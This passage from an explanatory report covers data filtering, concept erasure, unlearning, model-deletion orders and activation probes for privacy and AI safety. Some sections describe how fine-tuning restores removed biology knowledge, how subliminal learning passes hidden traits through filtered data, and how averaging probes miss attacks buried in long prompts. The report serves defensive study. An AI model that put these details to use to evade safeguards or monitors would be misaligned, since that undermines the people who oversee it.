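In three of the models, they then removed the direction associated with one attribute from conversations that hinted at two. This often reduced the overall effect of the hint more than telling the model to ignore demographics did, and that instruction sometimes made the stereotyping worse. The effect was less consistent when they counted stereotyped films. Films tied to the targeted attribute became significantly rarer in seven of 18 settings, and films tied to the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven.

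In the most selective case, removing gender led a Mistral model to recommend about 0.85 fewer gender-stereotyped films per list of five, with almost no change in race-stereotyped films. In one Qwen model, removing race reduced age-related films almost as much. That could be harmful if the user is a child, because the model also uses age to recommend suitable films. Yan and colleagues did not test whether a probe could still detect an attribute after they removed its direction.

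### What concept erasure guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, was designed to give a mathematical guarantee against such probes. It edits a set of vectors so that every group has the same average, for example men and women:

E[x | man] = E[x | woman]

A linear probe's average score for a group is the score it would give to the group's average vector. If two groups have the same average vector, the probe gives them the same average score. Under the usual measures of error, variation around that score never reduces the probe's expected error, so no linear probe can have a lower expected error than always making the same prediction.

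LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible change. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the attribute, and reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the common practice of steering a concept out of a model is the special case of LEACE in which the vectors average zero and already vary equally in every direction.

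Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT embeddings of short biographies. Linear probes could then predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 15.8 points, even though linear probes still could not detect gender.

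### What can remain after erasure

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding contains a single number, with these values for nurses and surgeons:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 6 (80% of the women) | 0 (20% of the men) |
| Surgeons | 16 (20% of the women) | 10 (80% of the men) |
| Average | 8 | 8 |

LEACE would leave these numbers unchanged because the averages already match, and an ordinary linear probe could not predict gender from them. But anyone who knows that Daniel is a nurse can tell his gender from the number. Even without the profession, a non-linear model could learn to classify 0 and 10 as men and 6 and 16 as women.

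He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this kind of leakage in real embeddings. When they applied LEACE to four vision models' embeddings of face pictures, across 85 pairs of attributes, leakage within groups persisted for all four models. They also tested chest X-rays that a hospital might share so that others could detect a collapsed lung. After they used LEACE to erase information about chest tubes, which reveal past treatment, an attacker could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

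He and colleagues prove that linear methods cannot avoid this conflict. If the attribute correlates with the task, no edit can hide the attribute both in the whole population and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the task. They propose erasing it within each diagnosis instead, which recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. The diagnosis can still reveal the attribute, however. If 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without one had a collapsed lung, someone could predict the tube from the diagnosis alone with an AUC of 0.8.

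The same limit applies to chatbots. To answer a question about insulin doses, a chatbot has to represent the question as being about diabetes, and that topic is strong evidence about the user. Erasing "this user has diabetes" while keeping "this question is about diabetes" would hide little.

Erasure is also harder when a model represents an attribute in many directions. An older method repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions it finds. In BERT, Belrose and colleagues deleted 360 dimensions this way over 20 rounds, but a probe could still identify parts of speech better than chance. LEACE blocked linear probes by removing only 17 dimensions. But Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can block every non-linear probe without damaging the rest of the vector, unless its user knows exactly what process generated the data.

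Erasing a direction is therefore useful for reducing bias, provided the developer refits any later classifier and rechecks its decisions. Developers should not promise that erasure removes the attribute completely. A company that shares edited embeddings should still restrict who receives them and test whether non-linear attacks that use the task labels can recover the attribute.

### Whether a momentary feature is personal data

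The GDPR's definition of personal data sets no minimum duration, so it can cover the activations behind a chatbot's answer even though they may exist for only a few seconds. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. If Daniel has logged in and the model's estimate of his income changes which flights it offers him, the estimate relates to an identifiable person through its effect. This is true even though the estimate is a pattern of numbers and may be wrong.

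The opposing argument is practical. Each answer involves a huge number of activations, most of which nobody ever interprets. Rights to copy and erase them would do little for Daniel, because he couldn't read the copy and the activations would usually be gone before he could have them erased. If every temporary representation of an illness counted as health data, a chatbot might need explicit consent before answering any medical question. The American court in *Zellmer* gave less protection to a face signature that Facebook discarded almost at once, and the danger to Daniel is similarly small if nobody reads or keeps the activations.

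Treating a momentary feature as personal data makes most sense when the feature changes how a provider treats an identifiable user, or when someone reads it. The duties that matter then are fairness and limits on use, because they apply while the model is producing its answer. A regulator could check compliance without access to the model's internals by sending matched conversations, as Yan and colleagues did, and comparing the flights, prices or advice that come back. If these differ, the developer can use probes and steering to look for the cause.

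The case for lighter duties no longer holds once the provider stores a model's representation of a user or anything derived from it. Someone with both the weights and the key-value states in OpenAI's cache, for example, could continue the conversation and ask the model about the user. A saved probe score or written description adds to a profile of the user, as a chatbot's stored memory does, and the user should be able to see it and have it deleted. Developers who want to audit how their models represent people should use invented users or volunteers where they can, and delete the scores and descriptions when the audit ends.

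## Whether removing the source data removes the harm

To keep a harmful fact or habit out of a model, a developer can filter the data before training, change or destroy the model afterwards, or monitor its activations while it runs. Only filtering acts on the source data. It can prevent some harms that later controls handle badly, but it misses others entirely.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

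O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a language model lacks dangerous knowledge of biology if the developer removes the subject from its training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got all the text and the others got filtered versions. The full filter had two steps:

1. A program searched each document for words from a list that a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 biology papers. More than 90% of documents passed this check and stayed in.
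2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the word check, about 8% of the main training text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

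O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the removed subject by fine-tuning them on relevant papers. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of the best of these safeguards, circuit breaking, retrains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject.

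This resistance is impressive for a safeguard on published weights, but an attack of this size took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good text to train on. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, which would deter an amateur more than a government.

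Filtering also failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence they tested worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract. Filtering is therefore a weak safeguard for a model that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could often find the paper without the model's help.

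### Where filtering works best

Other researchers have had less success filtering out toxic text. Their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no specific knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

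Results from small models may not apply to large ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions that one form of filtering failed in a test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and raises the question of whether models that learn more from each example need more thorough filters. Filtering can also remove too much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding the whole document is wasteful.

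Daniel's phone number is a precise fact that may appear in only a few documents, so leaving those out should work well. But if a model infers from his shopping that he has coeliac disease, filtering out documents about him would not remove the pattern it uses, because that pattern comes from other people's data.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

A filter can remove only what it recognises. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a trait from data that contains no visible trace of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals, including wolves:

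1. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

With the open model Qwen 2.5 and its usual system prompt, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

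Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ_T. On the number prompts, this changes its outputs by about JΔ_T, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. A student with the same starting weights has the same J. If it takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error and a step size of η, its weights change by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T. The overlap between the two changes is:

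Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. The argument doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because that student has a different J.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait in the models' activations. The instruction to love an animal moved the teacher's activations mainly in one direction, and training on the numbers moved the student's in a similar direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait.

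In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo showed that subliminal learning does not require a shared base model. Cloud and colleagues' tests between models with different starting weights had mostly found no transfer, which made a shared base seem necessary. Tang and colleagues compared students trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward an animal with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical rise in probability when it did.

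| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Using different base models for the teacher and student greatly weakens the effect but doesn't rule it out. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its number lists, the effect was not consistently stronger in pairs that shared the same model.

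Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter, and usually weakened when they changed the system prompt. Tang and colleagues saw it with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million weights. Most of these experiments transferred a liking for an animal, so they do not show that Daniel's phone number could pass between models inside a list of random numbers. Even so, they show that reading model-written training data is not enough to establish that it is safe, so developers should also record which model wrote it and test the model they train on it.

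Inspecting a trained model can reveal traits that inspecting its training data misses. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies these traits without the training data, by comparing the student's adapter with directions for particular words in the base model.

### Screening data by its effect on the model

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, let a developer screen training examples by their likely effect instead of their wording. From a written description of a trait, such as flattery, software gets a model to produce some answers that show the trait and some that do not. The persona vector, v, is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. For each training example, the software compares the activations for the example's answer, a, with those for the answer the model would have given by itself, a′:

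score = (a − a′) · v / ‖v‖

If a is (2, 3), a′ is (1, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then a − a′ is (1, 2) and the score is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. A high score predicts that training on the example will push the model towards the trait. A flattering example can score close to zero if the model would have flattered the user just as much anyway.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this method catches examples that filters based on language models miss. In Anthropic's tests on real conversations, for example, some requests for romantic role-play scored highly for flattery, and answers to vague questions for making things up.

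Later work supports the general approach. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used a probe to find the data sources most responsible for a harmful behaviour, and leaving those sources out reduced the behaviour by 84%. *Concept Influence* (2026) improves accuracy by combining persona vectors with an estimate of how each example changes the weights. Simpler filters can also work. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues studied models that become broadly harmful after training on bad advice. They found that rating each example's harmfulness also identified the examples that mattered.

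Persona vectors detect only the traits that a developer has thought to describe. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two sets of training data that taught a model the same false facts in different ways. Only the flattery vector separated the two sets on all seven facts, and even that separation was hard to interpret as a sign of the harm in question.

### Why deleting a record leaves the model unchanged

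During training, software reads Daniel's record, adjusts the model's weights and moves on to the next record. Deleting his record later does not reverse the adjustment. For simple calculations, a company can work out the result without him. If ten customers, including Daniel, spend €320 on average and he spends €500, the average for the other nine is (10 × 320 − 500) / 9 = €300. Large neural networks have no such formula, because Daniel's record also affected how every later record changed the weights.

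Exact unlearning produces the same result as training again without the deleted records. Let A be the training procedure, D the dataset, F the records to forget and U the unlearning procedure. For every set S of possible models:

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S]

The definition compares probabilities because training involves random choices. Approximate unlearning allows the two probabilities to differ slightly, for example by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction, as in differential privacy.

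Retraining from scratch is exact but takes a lot of compute. An exact method that takes less compute is to split the data into ten parts, train a separate model on each part and combine their predictions. To remove Daniel's record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers have to choose this design before training, so they cannot apply it to an existing model such as Llama 3. The method also takes a lot of compute for large models.

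Developers usually make a language model "unlearn" something by training it further so that it becomes less likely to give the unwanted answer. Bogen and colleagues call this output suppression. It is neither exact nor approximate unlearning in the sense above, and it doesn't guarantee anything about what remains in the weights.

### When suppressed knowledge returns

Suppressed knowledge often returns when someone trains the model again. *BLADE* (2026) presents a new method and tests it on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model forgets the chosen authors and still answers other questions well. In the test with the fewest authors to forget, the new method scored 0.97 and the next best scored 0.83. One more pass of training on the forgotten material weakened both methods.

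An attacker may not need the forgotten material to restore what the model knew. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that harmless data can bring back the forgotten answers, and attributes this to similar sentence structure. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few examples on the forgotten subject or a related one fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated text did not. The risk therefore depends on what the model's next owner trains it on, which the developer who published it cannot control.

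A model can relearn deleted data even if the unlearning method removed it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies embeddings of a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. A model retrained without the deleted facts still recovered some of them after further training, presumably because the remaining facts made them easy to infer. A fair test therefore gives an unlearned model and a retrained one the same extra training. If the unlearned model recovers much more, it probably still contained the data.

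### What removal cannot promise

Bogen and colleagues argue that even perfect removal would disappoint many policymakers, because removing data and preventing an output are different goals. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training data included people's own photographs of the character.

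The same can happen with private information. Suppose a company retrains its medical model without Daniel's record. If a user types in his age, address and symptoms, the model may still infer his illness from what it learned about similar patients. Retraining would at least stop the company from using his record without his consent, and Bogen and colleagues accept that this may be enough for some deletion requests.

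Someone also has to decide which data is Daniel's. If the company removes only portraits of him, he remains in family photographs, but removing every picture with him in the background discards many pictures of other people. Blocking outputs can also require keeping his data, because a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out his phone number may have to store the number.

These arguments are strong against any promise that unlearning erases a person from a model, but weaker against treating output suppression as a reasonable effort when the developer hosts the model and outsiders cannot retrain the weights without permission. Bogen and colleagues compare output suppression to a 2019 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results within the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

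### Orders to destroy models

A regulator can avoid the difficulty of removing one person's data from a model by ordering the company to delete the whole model. The FTC did this in the 2021 Everalbum order described earlier, which covered photographs, face embeddings and models. According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the models included any developed even partly with users' biometric information.

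Each category needed its own instruction. If Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it could still have recognised the same people from their embeddings. If it had deleted the embeddings too, it would still have kept the valuable part, a network that could recognise people who had never used the app. The World Privacy Forum quotes Commissioner Chopra's view that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The company, by then also known as Paravision, settled a separate lawsuit under the Illinois biometric law on 1 February 2021, according to Weil.

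The FTC has since reached similar settlements over other kinds of data. In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' consent, and to pay $1.5 million. In 2023, Amazon's doorbell company Ring agreed to delete models and other products derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. Later that year, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images from its face recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct other companies to do the same.

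The main objection to deleting a model is that it can be disproportionate to the breach. Suppose a hospital group trains a model on a million patient records, and 1,000 of them lack the necessary consent. Destroying the model also destroys what it learned from the other 999,000, and patients may lose a useful tool. Bogen and colleagues think that deleting a whole model at one person's request would probably stretch the GDPR too far.

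That objection is weak in Everalbum's case. The FTC alleged that the company had misled its users, whose photographs were central to the product. If a company could delete the photographs but keep its model, it would still profit from having taken them.

For the hospital group, a better order would set a deadline for retraining without the 1,000 records and let doctors use the old model until then. The group would have to train the model again but would keep what it had obtained lawfully. It can do this only if it has tracked which data went into which model, so regulators should require such tracking before anything goes wrong.

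### Unlawfully trained models in Europe

European regulators can also order a developer to delete a model. According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, they can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the part of the data it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate.

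The opinion also considers whether anyone may go on using such a model:

- If the model still contains personal data and its developer uses it, the regulator has to decide case by case whether the breach during training makes the later use unlawful as well.
- If another company uses the model, that company should first have made an appropriate check of how the developer trained it, including whether a court or regulator had found a breach.
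- If the developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it, the breach should not affect the later operation of the model. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that users enter.

The rule on anonymous models makes sense if it aims to protect the people in the training data, because nobody can extract anything about them. But it lets a developer keep the benefit of a breach, which the FTC's orders were designed to prevent. A large enough fine could remove that benefit. The problem should be rare with large language models, since few developers can prove theirs are anonymous. It is more likely with a small model trained with differential privacy on records the developer had no right to use.

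### Catching dangerous requests inside the model

A developer that hosts its own model can also watch for dangerous requests as they arrive, including those that supply the missing information in the prompt. It can do this with an activation classifier, a probe that scores each token for danger and raises an alarm if the scores stay high over several tokens. The model already computes its activations, so reading them adds little processing.

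Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe that reads every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, and that a small separate language model that reads the text needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic built a system that uses a probe and a text classifier to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe checks every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, the text classifier reads the conversation, and the system decides whether to block it from a weighted average of the two scores. The table compares this design with three that used only text classifiers. Computing use is relative to the oldest design, and a serious failure means a tester got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

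| Design | Computing cost | Real requests refused | Serious failures per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One check of prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

With the probe, the system used about an eighth as much compute as the design with two text classifiers, but it refused slightly more real requests, about one in 2,000 instead of one in 2,800. The difference in serious failures is less certain, because the last two rows are based on only one failure and five failures. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of requests to the text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the text classifier made different mistakes, so they worked better together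 than either did alone.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are harder to separate from innocent ones because defenders ask many of the same questions. The table compares probes with Gemini models that read the prompt as text. The overall error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most.

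| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, innocent security questions | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, very long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Best-supported new probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
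| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short attack buried in a million tokens of code barely changes the result. The new probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It was somewhat less accurate overall than the two best text classifiers but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Running Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score was inconclusive gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

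A probe with these error rates should not block requests by itself. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are attacks. The new probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. A text classifier can check the roughly 7,000 flagged prompts with far less compute than it would need to check all million.

How much compute a probe needs also depends on who runs the model. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that reading activations takes almost no extra compute only if the monitored model has already processed the text and the system has kept the activations. A company that wants to check text from elsewhere has to run the model on it first. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the probe.

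Monitoring also creates new records about users. If a biology teacher's question triggers a false alarm, the provider may store a note linking the teacher to biological weapons. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, 500 of every million requests are refused, and most of these are probably innocent. Providers should delete the scores assigned to requests they allow, and let people challenge any flag that affects their account.

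### What each control prevents, and what it costs

| Control | What it can prevent | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before training | A model learning specialist knowledge, or private details found in few documents | Information in the prompt, inferences from other people's data, traits with no visible trace | Little computing power, but some useful text |
| Screening data by its effect on activations | Unwanted habits that a content filter misses | Traits that nobody described in advance | Running the model on every example |
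| Retraining without certain records | Continued use of data without consent | Similar answers drawn from other data | A new training run |
| Output suppression | Casual users getting an answer from a hosted model | Recovery by anyone who can fine-tune the weights | Little computing power, but possible damage to other answers |
| Destroying the model | A company profiting from data it took unlawfully | Copies that others already hold | Everything the model learned lawfully |
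| Activation classifier | Dangerous requests to a hosted model | Use of downloaded weights | Some innocent requests refused, and records about users |

Removing data takes far less computing power before training than after. In the biology experiment, running the classifier took 0.83% of the computing power used for training. Removing the same documents after training would have required a new training run. Developers therefore have a strong reason to settle objections from people like Daniel, and decide which subjects to exclude, before training starts.
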